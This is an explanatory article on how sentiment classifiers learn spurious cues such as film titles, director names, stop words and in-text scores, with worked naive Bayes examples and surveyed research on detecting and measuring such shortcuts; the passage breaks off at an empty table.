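# Spurious correlations in sentiment classifiers and being right for the wrong reasons

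## What does it mean for a sentiment classifier to be right for the wrong reasons?

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a text, such as a film review, a product review or a survey answer, expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion, usually by labelling it positive or negative. Engineers rarely write its rules by hand. Instead, a learning procedure works out from labelled texts which features go with which label. If reviews that mention a certain director happen to be mostly favourable, the director's name can predict the label as well as the word "superb" does, and a classifier that relies on the name will usually give the correct answer. Such a classifier is right for the wrong reasons, meaning that its output is correct but the features it relied on do not justify it.

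Machine learning researchers borrowed the phrase "right for the wrong reasons" from ordinary English. Hugo (2013), in *Fun with phrases*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found the related "for all the wrong reasons" in *The Atlantic Monthly* of May 1919 and possibly in a 1906 novel. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the phrase to describe models in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used it as a title in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

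*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) treats "right for the wrong reasons" as another name for the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse who seemed to do sums by scraping his hoof. His answers were correct, but he took the cue to stop from his trainer (heise online, *Smart Hans effect*).

Ross and colleagues also offer a definition, in which a model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. They cite a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk in patients with pneumonia. The pattern was present in the records because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them.

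### From labelled reviews to a test score

*Thumbs up?*, an early study of sentiment classifiers by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), used film reviews from the archive of an internet newsgroup. Film reviews were convenient because many reviewers give stars or a score, which a program can turn into a label without anyone having to read the review. The researchers allowed fewer than twenty reviews per author in each category, so that a few prolific writers would not dominate, and drew 700 positive and 700 negative reviews at random. They deleted the scores from the texts because a classifier could otherwise have copied them.

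Software splits each review into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Pang and colleagues also counted punctuation marks as tokens, and kept the 16,165 tokens that occurred at least four times. Training gives every token a weight, whether it is a word like "awful", a surname or a comma. The weight is a number that sets how strongly the token's presence counts towards one label or the other.

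Learning from counts turns up useful signs that few people would think of, along with signs that nobody would accept as a reason. When two graduate students listed the words they expected to matter, their lists labelled 58 and 64 per cent of the reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50. The researchers drew up a list of fourteen items after looking at the counts, and it reached 69 per cent. That list included "still", the question mark and the exclamation mark, but the counts covered the test data as well, which inflated its score. Naive Bayes, which learns a weight for every token, reached 78.7 per cent using how often each token occurred and 81.0 per cent using only whether the token was present.

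These percentages are held-out accuracies. Researchers set aside part of the labelled data, train the classifier on the rest, and count how many of the reserved reviews it labels correctly. Pang and colleagues used cross-validation, splitting the data into three parts, using each part once as the test set, and averaging the results. This procedure is good at exposing memorisation, since a classifier that had only stored its training reviews would do poorly on new ones. But the new reviews come from the same newsgroup and the same circle of reviewers, so any patterns peculiar to that source will also appear in the test.

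### A film title that outweighs an opinion

Naive Bayes is simple enough to work through by hand, and *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a draft textbook chapter, still presents it together with sentiment. The example here is the film title *Titanic*, which *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses to explain a causal distinction. It is a teaching example, not a measured finding, because that paper's experiments deal with inference between sentences, not reviews. The counts in the following table are made up.

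Suppose that the training data consist of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and that three words occur in them as follows.

| Word | Positive reviews containing it | Negative reviews containing it | Odds, positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| wonderful | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| dull | 20 | 100 | 1 to 5 |

"Titanic" occurs in 90 of 500 positive reviews and 10 of 500 negative ones. The classifier learns this nine-to-one ratio as the word's weight.

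To label a new review, the classifier applies Bayes' rule. The odds that the review is positive, given its words, equal the odds before one has seen any words, multiplied by the probability of those words in a positive review and divided by their probability in a negative one. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, among reviews with the same label, the presence of one word is independent of the presence of any other. The calculation then splits into one factor per word:

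odds of positive = P(positive) / P(negative) × P(word 1 | positive) / P(word 1 | negative) × P(word 2 | positive) / P(word 2 | negative) × …

The vertical bar means "given". With 500 reviews for each label, the first factor is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier here ignores words absent from the review and uses raw counts. Pang and colleagues instead added one to each count (a step called smoothing) so that a word never seen with one of the labels would not determine the result by itself. The word "was" is presumably equally common in positive and negative reviews, so its factor is 1.

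For "Titanic was wonderful", the odds that the review is positive are 9 × 5, or 45 to 1, so the probability is 45/(45 + 1), or about 0.978. The classifier confidently and correctly labels the review positive, but the title "Titanic" multiplied the odds by nine, while the opinion "wonderful" multiplied them by only five. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the title contributes 2.20 of the total 3.81, or 58 per cent.

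The classifier labels the complaint "Titanic was dull" as positive. "Titanic" contributes a factor of 9 to the odds and "dull" a factor of 1/5, so the odds that the review is positive are 9 to 5, a probability of 0.64. If the reviewer had said the same of a film whose title did not affect the odds, the odds would have been 1 to 5, a probability of 0.17.

The link between the film's title and praise is a spurious correlation because it holds in the data even though the title does not make the label right. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to make its predictions, as this classifier does. The difference matters because data may contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

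"Titanic was wonderful" is, strictly, a mixed case. Without the title, the odds would still be 5 to 1 and the label would still be correct, so "wonderful" was a right reason and would have been enough on its own. In a favourable review that says only that *Titanic* had the writer in tears, the other words may carry no weight, and the correct label (at odds of 9 to 1) depends on the title alone. Someone who sees only the labels cannot distinguish these two cases from each other, or from the output of a classifier that ignores titles.

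If the people who admire *Titanic* are also the people who write "wonderful", then multiplying nine by five, as the naive assumption allows, counts some of the evidence twice. Methods that fit all the weights together can correct for this overlap, but they still give the title a weight if it helps to predict the label of reviews whose other words don't settle it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a model of this kind to sentences from film reviews, and "spielberg" was among its strongly positive words.

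### Why the test score stays high

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the number or size of its errors on the labels, and the labels do not record anyone's reasons. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a crude rule already gives mostly correct outputs, training does little to make the model learn anything harder. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk (He, 2022), illustrates this with six invented reviews. The three favourable ones end in an exclamation mark and the three unfavourable ones do not. "Positive if it ends in an exclamation mark" and "positive if it recommends the film" both fit all six, and the two rules give different answers only when a seventh reviewer complains, with an exclamation mark, of having wasted two hours. In the newsgroup reviews of 2002, the exclamation mark was evidently associated with unfavourable reviews, since Pang and colleagues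 listed it as a negative sign.

A held-out test cannot show which of two rules a classifier has learned if both do well on it. In another 1,000 reviews from the source that supplied the *Titanic* data, about 90 positive and 10 negative ones will name the film. A classifier that labels every review containing "Titanic" as positive will be right about 90 of those 100 reviews. The same rule applied to "wonderful" is right 100 times out of 120, or 83 per cent, so on this test the title is better evidence of a favourable opinion than the word "wonderful".

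Held-out accuracy may even be higher for the worse classifier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test reviews mention *Titanic*, and 90 of those are positive. One classifier ignores the title and labels 85 per cent of reviews correctly, whatever film they discuss. A second is equally accurate on the 900 reviews that do not mention *Titanic*, but calls the other 100 positive. It gets 765 of the 900 and 90 of the 100 right, which makes 85.5 per cent overall. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy will therefore pick the classifier with the shortcut, and a larger test set from the same source would only confirm that choice. Cross-validation does not help either, because each part of the data contains roughly the same mixture of reviews. Kauffmann and colleagues state generally that cross-validation does not detect Clever Hans strategies.

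A film's title is evidence of a review's sentiment. Someone guessing the verdict of a review they hadn't read would be sensible to ask which film it was about. But that guess would be based on how other reviewers judged the film, while the label is supposed to reflect what this reviewer wrote. As long as the reviews come from the same source, such guesses mostly match the labels, so confusing the two does little harm.

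Suppose a studio now releases a new film called *Titanic* and critics hate it. Of the next 100 reviews that contain the word, 10 are positive and 90 are negative. The unchanged classifier labels all 100 as positive, so its accuracy on reviews containing the word falls from 90 per cent to 10. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Wang and Culotta describe the same danger if Spielberg makes a bad film.

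Ross and colleagues produced such a shift on purpose by adding a grey patch to a corner of every image in a set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network labelled 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 55 per cent of the test images. On the original images, without patches, it had scored 98 and 96 per cent. The patches therefore raised training accuracy slightly while making the classifier much worse. Testing on images with the same informative patches would not have revealed the problem.

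### Splitting the average

The collapse after the new film could have been predicted by dividing the *Titanic* reviews in the original test data into two groups. The majority group contains the examples on which the shortcut gives the right label, here the 90 positive reviews. The minority group contains those on which it gives the wrong label, here the 10 negative reviews. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worse. Wang and Culotta, who divide their test sentences this way, use the term worst-case accuracy.

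With only three words in the vocabulary, no review that names *Titanic* can come out negative, because "dull" at 1 to 5 never outweighs the title at 9 to 1. The two imaginary classifiers compare as follows.

| Accuracy on | Classifier that uses the title | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 test reviews | 85.5% | 85% |
| Majority group (90 reviews) | 100% | 85% |
| Minority group (10 reviews) | 0% | 85% |
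| *Titanic* reviews after the bad film | 10% | 85% |

The accuracy on all *Titanic* reviews is an average of the two group accuracies, weighted by the size of the groups. For the first classifier that was 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90 per cent, and the bad film merely exchanged the weights. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights. It is a floor under the average however the mixture of the two groups changes, provided that the reviews within each group remain of the same sort. (The names refer to the original data: the 90 hostile reviews of the new film belong to the minority group, numerous as they are.)

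Average accuracy can hide such gaps in real classifiers too. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections, and its accuracy was 88.6 per cent with both classes weighted equally. It classified every image from one collection correctly, but its accuracy on the other was 75.2 per cent, and it raised a false alarm for 40 per cent of the images there without the disease. They traced the problem to written annotations on the images, which the underlying model had used to judge which images were alike. They note that anyone who did not know where the images came from could easily have missed the gap.

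The film reviews present the same difficulty. To compute worst-group accuracy for the title, someone must first suspect that the title is a spurious cue and have some negative reviews that contain it. If all 100 reviews of *Titanic* in the original data had been favourable, the held-out set would probably have contained no counterexample, and the unsmoothed odds for the word would have been infinite.

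## Which irrelevant words have sentiment classifiers been found to use?

Sentiment classifiers have learned to use the names of film-makers, first names, words for women and men, and scores such as "7/10" that reviewers leave in their text. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that statistics of the data alone, such as a correlation between a word and the label, cannot show that a model exploits a pattern. A large weight on the word is a property of the trained model itself. If deleting or replacing the word changes the prediction, the model used the word on that text.

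*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) sorts the shortcuts of text classifiers into occurrence, style and concept. Most of the shortcuts measured in sentiment classifiers are occurrence shortcuts, where the classifier relies on the presence of a particular term, its synonyms or other words of the same category.

### Names with large weights

The "spielberg" that carried a strongly positive weight came from a logistic regression that Wang and Culotta fitted to 10,662 sentences from film reviews, half of them positive. Logistic regression adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and turns the total into a probability:

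P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The odds of a positive label are therefore e^total, and a word with a weight of 1 multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. Wang and Culotta show a few of the strongest words. The positive words include "spielberg" and "animated" as well as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The negative words include "boring", "failure" and "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. The weight of "seagal" was larger than that of "failure", so the actor's name counted more heavily against a film. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of "performances", which a classifier may learn to treat as a sign of praise.

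In a model this simple, a word's weight also determines the effect of deleting it. Deleting "spielberg" from a sentence lowers the odds by exactly the factor the name contributed, but the label changes only if the other words leave the odds close enough to even. A neural network has no single weight for each word, so researchers have to change the text to learn how a word affects the prediction.

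Spurious words were common among those the classifiers weighted most heavily. Wang and Culotta kept every word with a weight above 1 or below -1, which gave 366 words for the film reviews, and two annotators sorted a subset by hand. A word counted as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in labelling a sentence. The annotators marked 174 of the film words as genuine and 90, about a third of those they judged, as spurious. In sentences from reviews of Kindle e-books, 119 words were spurious and 100 were genuine. The annotators agreed on about 96 per cent of the words and disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

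### Separating spurious words from genuine ones

Sorting hundreds of words by hand is slow and must be repeated for each new dataset, so Wang and Culotta tried to predict the annotators' judgments from the data. They started by asking whether a sentence containing "spielberg" would have had a different label if another word had replaced it.

Nobody can rerun the review with another director, so they look for a natural comparison. For each sentence containing the word, they remove the word and keep up to five words on either side. BERT, a neural network trained beforehand on large amounts of text, turns this context into a list of numbers. The program then searches the other sentences for the most similar context in which the word does not occur, and compares the two labels. With +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the average over the N sentences that contain word w is

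effect of w = (1/N) × sum of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

Statisticians call the average difference in label between sentences containing a word and matched sentences without it an average treatment effect, where the "treatment" is the presence of the word. For example, a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is matched with a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie that". Positive sentences are labelled 1 and negative ones −1, so the difference is 2, which is evidence that "refreshing" is a genuine sentiment word. A sentence praising a film's direction by "spielberg" is matched with one about direction by "kevin". Both are positive, so the difference is 0. If most pairs for "spielberg" have a difference of 0, the name probably does not determine the label.

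The method depends on good matches, and the "refreshing" pair is a doubtful one. "Rare" is not a particularly negative word, so its sentence was presumably labelled negative because of something after the ten-word window. Wang and Culotta recognise that poor matches bias the estimate, so they don't use the treatment effect by itself. They train a second logistic regression on the hand labels to predict whether a word is spurious. Its features include the word's treatment effect, the same effect for the five closest matches only, the word's weight in the original classifier, and several measures of how similar the matched contexts were. The similarity of the matches was itself informative, since words with close matches tended to be genuine.

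The word classifier scored an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.776 on the film reviews and 0.657 on the Kindle reviews. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen spurious word a higher "spurious" score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier did slightly better on the Kindle words (0.699) when it was trained on the film words instead of Kindle words, which suggests that one batch of hand labels can serve for more than one kind of review.

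These scores are high enough to produce a list of words for a person to check, but too low for a program to discard words unsupervised. "Culture", "russian" and "cinema" were correctly identified as probably spurious, while the predictions for "unique" and "ages" did not match the annotators' judgments. Many of the errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

### What deleting the words did

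Wang and Culotta next removed words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tested it separately on the majority group (such as positive sentences with "spielberg" or negative ones with "seagal") and the minority group. On the minority group, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. On the majority group, it fell by about 20 points for both kinds of review. For the two groups combined, it declined gradually as they removed more words.

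This trade-off follows from how the groups are made up. AUC here measures how reliably the classifier scores positive sentences above negative ones. In the minority group, every positive sentence contains a word that lowers its score and every negative sentence contains a word that raises its score, so deleting those words improves AUC. In the majority group, the same words widen the gap between positive and negative sentences, so deleting them reduces AUC. Wang and Culotta's combined set had more majority sentences, as ordinary test data would, so the losses outweighed the gains.

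The fall in the combined score therefore doesn't show that the deleted words were good reasons for the classifier's predictions. The gain on the minority group also needs to be interpreted cautiously, because deleting a misleading clue doesn't help the classifier recognise opinions it could not recognise before.

A cruder remedy is to keep only words that appear in published lists of opinion words. Wang and Culotta tried this with 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words, and it did worse than their own selection. The lists lacked words that matter only in one kind of review, such as "typo" in e-book reviews. They were also inadequate for words whose sentiment depends on context, such as "joke", which is positive when someone tells a good joke but negative when a reviewer calls the film a joke.

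### Stop words that predict the label

Unlike names, stop words (very frequent words such as "and", "of" and "the") have almost no plausible connection with quality, and search engines and text classifiers often discard them. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) reduced each text to its stop words, shuffled them to destroy any remaining phrases, and trained BERT on the result. Positive and negative texts were equally frequent, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

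| Texts | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words only | Stop-word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Stanford film-review sentences | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Tweets, by emotion | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

The last column needs no neural network, since it comes from what is essentially the naive Bayes calculation restricted to stop words.

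Not all of this accuracy is spurious. Liusie and colleagues took their stop words from the NLTK library's standard list, which includes "not", "no", "too" and "very". A review full of "not" and "too" is more likely to be a complaint, so these words are weak evidence of sentiment. The number of stop words also indicates roughly how long the original review was, because shuffling does not change that number.

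The table's more important limitation is that its models were given only stop words. To see what an ordinary classifier learns, Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDB reviews, then tested it on only the shuffled stop words from new reviews. It labelled 57.7 per cent correctly, and a network of the same design without BERT's prior training reached 60.0 per cent, so both had learned some of the link between stop words and sentiment. Neither did better than chance on the stop words of tweets (50.0 and 50.5 per cent), so the link was specific to the film reviews.

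A model may use stop words when it has nothing else to go on, as in this test, but not when it has a complete review. The researchers therefore returned to complete texts and ranked them by how strongly their stop words were associated with positive reviews in the IMDB training data. They checked whether the models' predictions followed this ranking more closely than the true labels did. On tweets, the predictions of the network without prior training clearly did, while BERT's showed only a mild tendency to. So BERT, the better model, made little use of stop words even though they correlate quite strongly with the label.

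Liusie and colleagues argue that the learned stop-word bias harms performance on new kinds of text. When they moved the models from IMDB reviews to tweets, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 71.2 per cent and the other network's from 88.2 to 59.1. But tweets also differ from film reviews in vocabulary, length and subject, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss is due to stop words.

### Swapping the person in a sentence

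Two sentences that differ only in the person they mention should usually get the same sentiment score. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested this on 219 submissions from 50 teams in a competition on emotion in tweets. Only 36 submissions predicted sentiment, meaning how positive the writer felt on a scale from 0 to 1. The others predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness.

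Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven sentence patterns, such as "The conversation with … was …", and filled the first gap with either one of a pair like "my mom" and "my dad" or one of forty first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans. Seven patterns also took a word for an emotion, such as "heartbreaking", and four were neutral, such as "I saw … in the market". The patterns produced 8,640 sentences. The teams ran their systems on these sentences and learned their purpose only after the competition. The test doesn't need a correct score for any sentence, because it only checks whether two scores differ.

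Of the 36 sentiment submissions, 22 consistently gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men, while 5 showed no statistically significant difference. Sentences with European American names scored higher than those with African American names in 29 submissions and lower in 4, with no significant difference in the other 3.

The differences were mostly small. The significant ones averaged at most 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, and in those 29 submissions the gap was about 0.01 on the sentence patterns where African American names scored lower. A shift of that size would rarely turn a positive label into a negative one. It would matter more if someone averaged the scores of thousands of texts to compare groups of people, because averaging does not remove a consistent error. Single pairs could differ far more, by up to 0.34 across all submissions.

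A submission without a significant gender difference can also be sensitive to gender. Among the submissions that predicted anger, the 12 without a significant difference changed their scores by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, which is more than the others did. The test measured whether scores differed consistently, and these changes went in both directions. Most of the submissions without significant differences also did poorly on the competition's real tweets.

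Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave the cause open. Their own baseline learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets. Its scores on the name comparisons varied by less than 0.002, and on sentiment they leaned slightly towards African American names, the opposite of most submissions. The teams had also used word lists and networks trained on other text, and these may well have caused the larger differences.

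### Company names

Later audits apply the same kind of swap to company names, using prompted language models. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) has a model rate a financial text from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without, and counts the difference between the two scores as bias.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, audited 16 openly available models using the names of 1,200 companies, as well as politicians and countries. They had another model write about 1,000 sentences per task, each with a gap for the name and enough information to determine the label regardless of the name. Google received the most favourable score of any company, +0.82, and Coca-Cola received +0.64. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, was at the other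 end with −0.59. Larger models showed larger differences.

These scores are limited as evidence about sentiment because they pool it with three other tasks, such as judging financial risk. They are also in units of the spread between companies on the same sentence, so a model whose output barely changes with the name can still produce a score of 0.8. The ranking shows that the models consistently favour some names, but not how many labels would change. It seems to hold outside the artificial sentences. With one of the models, Llama-3-70B, the companies' scores on real English financial texts had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the generated ones.

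### Scores inside the review

Pang and colleagues deleted reviewers' scores from the review texts in 2002, and Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, did so automatically for a later collection. The widely used IMDB collection of full reviews still contains some scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 of these reviews and tested it on 100 others that each included a score. They changed only the score in the text.

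| Change to the score | Predictions that changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 9 |
| Replaced by 10 minus the score, so that 1 becomes 9 | 34 |
| Replaced by 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38 |

When the score was removed, BERT nearly always predicted the same label from the remaining words, so the score was seldom necessary. But when the score contradicted the words, BERT's label matched the score in more than a third of the reviews. A test that only deleted the score would have made BERT's reliance on it look much weaker.

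A more accurate classifier, a later relative of BERT that labelled 95.9 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, behaved similarly. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) tested it with a program that searches for small edits that reverse a model's label. One review praised the acting, the characters and the comedy, and ended with "7/10". Changing this to "4/10" alone made the prediction negative. Among 902 reviews where the program changed at most 5 per cent of the words, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were the tokens it most disproportionately removed to turn a positive prediction negative.

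Unlike a director's name, a numerical score in a review states the reviewer's opinion. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as a flaw in the data because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from the reviewer's prose. Someone who only wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film could reasonably use the score, although even they would hesitate over a "4/10" that followed several sentences of praise.

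### Planted actors

There seems to be no comparable measurement for film titles like *Titanic*. The closest is an experiment with actors' names in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025). They planted the correlation themselves so that they would know its strength. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences, chose one actor to go with positive reviews and another to go with negative ones, and substituted these names for those of the original actors in a small part of the training data. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the excerpts. They chose the actors arbitrarily, so the experiment tests how readily a model adopts such a shortcut, not the effect of any actor's real reputation. The shortened reviews also gave the model fewer other clues than full reviews would.

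When the planted names appeared in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "negative" one lowered the model's accuracy on positive test reviews from 84 to 54 per cent. Using the "positive" actor in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70 to 33 per cent. When the planted names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model mislabelled every review that contained the wrong actor. Even an imperfect correlation had an effect, as the wrong actor lowered accuracy by about 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1 per cent of the reviews and one in five of those had the opposite label.

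## When is a word's correlation with the label spurious?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens knew that their actors' names were irrelevant because they had planted them. In ordinary reviews, someone has to decide which words are irrelevant. Counts of words and labels are not enough to decide this, because "Titanic" and "wonderful" look much the same in them.

### A test that flags both words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for whether a word goes with one label more often than chance would explain. If half of all reviews are positive and a word carries no information about the label, about half of the reviews that contain it should be positive. Let n be the number of reviews containing the word, p the share of them that are positive, and p0 the share to expect if the word is uninformative, here 0.5. The test computes

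z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the deviation that chance alone tends to produce among n reviews. A z of 3 means the observed share is three standard errors above one half.

In the made-up naive Bayes counts, 90 of the 100 reviews that mention *Titanic* are positive. The standard error is √(0.25/100), or 0.05, so z = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8.0. "Wonderful" occurs in 120 reviews, of which 100 are positive. The positive share is 0.833 and the standard error is 0.0456, so z = 7.3.

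Testing thousands of words will produce some high scores by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the rate of false positives they will tolerate by the number of words tested. With their rate of 0.01 and 28,000 words, the threshold is a z of about 5. Both words exceed it, the film title by a wider margin.

The score also rises with the number of reviews that contain the word. A word with 60 per cent of its reviews positive scores 2.0 if it occurs in 100 reviews and 6.3 if it occurs in 1,000, so in a large collection the test will flag words with very slight imbalances. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The two words most strongly associated with "neither" were "for" and "to".

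### The claim that all of these correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues think the test correctly flags "wonderful". They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature alone gives any information about the label, and argue that understanding language is such a task. Their example is "amazing", which a reviewer can negate or use sarcastically. A competent reader takes account of this instead of deciding by the word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, whatever the word means.

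They grant that a review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be favourable, and that a classifier built only for accuracy should use this. But they want to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions, and a correct label doesn't show that if the machine can get it from "amazing" alone.

If single words are uninformative in principle, the correlations in real data need an explanation, and Gardner and colleagues offer a model of how people collect examples. Imagine an ideal stock of reviews in which every word is equally common under both labels. A collector draws reviews from it, but whenever a negative one contains "amazing", the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Out of 200 candidates containing the word, the 100 positive ones all survive and 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones do. The share of positive reviews among the survivors is

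p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share, 1/(2 − r), is one half when the rejection rate r is 0 and rises to 1 as r does. A rejection rate of 0.89 would produce the 90 per cent seen for "Titanic", and a rate of 0.8 would produce the 83 per cent seen for "wonderful". Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays the same while the standard error shrinks, which makes the word easier to flag.

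Gardner and colleagues present this as an approximation to the outcome of human bias and don't claim that collectors think this way. The approximation suits some data better than others. In the inference collection, paid workers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and those asked to contradict the first sentence evidently kept using the same words. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 training pairs with "nobody" that were contradictions and 13 that were not. The approximation suits film reviews less well, because nobody threw away the hostile reviews that contained "wonderful". People who enjoy a film use the word because of what it means, and no real body of reviews matches the ideal stock in which half of its uses are hostile. Serrano and colleagues apply the argument only to inference and duplicate-question detection, where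 they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

### The pizza example

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that these correlations do not all have the same standing. In its example, "the pizza was amazing," reviewers are assumed to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Another group of people might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also leaves the opinion the same, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

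A small artificial language has four kinds of review. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, which is 90 per cent when α is 0.8, the same as for "Titanic". The z-test would flag "pizza" in any reasonably large sample, even though swapping one dish for the other never changes the opinion in a sentence.

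The test can also miss a word that matters. Suppose half of the favourable reviews say the food was great and the other half say it wasn't disappointing, while half of the unfavourable reviews say it was disappointing and the other half say it wasn't great. "Great" is then equally common under both labels, so its expected z is zero. Yet replacing "great" with "disappointing" reverses the opinion in every sentence that contains it, as does adding or removing the negation.

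The words in this language are all uninformative only if α is zero and both kinds of review use negation exactly half the time. Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never meet these conditions, and that it can depart from them without anything one would call bias. A spurious word must therefore correlate with the label, but the correlation alone does not show that the word is spurious. The z-test can identify candidates, but deciding which of them are spurious requires knowledge of the task, such as the knowledge that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of the actors.

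### Invariance to a change

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this idea a definition. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

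f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Their example is a model that predicts a reviewer's star rating and changes its prediction when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, is replaced with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances. The naive Bayes classifier also breaks the rule. Replacing "Titanic" with an uninformative title in "Titanic was wonderful" lowers the probability it gives to a positive label, although the correct label stays the same.

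Genre and rating can be correlated even when genre has no effect on the rating. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. Or the collection may include only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies have but only excellent horror films do. Statisticians call the first mechanism confounding and the second selection. Either can change from one collection to the next while the language of praise stays the same.

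Nobody can observe how a reviewer would have written about another genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. If the rating came first and shaped the text, an invariant classifier's outputs for reviews with the same rating must have the same distribution in every genre. Passing this test doesn't prove invariance, because the distributions can match even if individual predictions still change with genre.

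They tried the check as a training penalty on Amazon clothing reviews, after replacing "the" and "a" with marked versions whose presence correlated with the rating. BERT trained with this penalty changed its predicted label on only 1.4 per cent of reviews when they switched the markings. With a penalty that compared marked and unmarked reviews regardless of rating, the figure was never below 2.8 per cent. This second penalty would have been appropriate if readers had assigned the label after reading the text, as in a vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause had linked Z to the label. The remedy therefore depends on how the labels were produced, which the counts do not record either.

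### Necessary words and sufficient words

A sentiment classifier's prediction should be invariant to "pizza" but should depend on "not", since a classifier that ignored "not" would misread "not good". Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases by asking what causes each correlation. "Titanic" and the label have a common cause, such as a search engine that returns mostly favourable reviews of famous films, and neither causes the other. "Not" is correlated with the label because it changes a sentence's meaning. Both mechanisms can apply to the same word, as when crowd workers habitually negate a sentence to contradict it.

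Joshi and colleagues measure the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to a text that contains the word and has the label y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to a text that lacks the word and has some other label.

PN = P(label would not be y if another word replaced this one | word present, rest of the text, label is y)

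PS = P(label would be y if this word were put in | word absent, rest of the text, label is not y)

To estimate PN, one replaces the word with random words that fit the sentence and checks each time whether the correct label has changed. The correct label depends on what the edited text says, not on a model's prediction. Both probabilities are defined for a single text, and averaging each over many texts gives its value for the word.

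| Word and label | PN | PS | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
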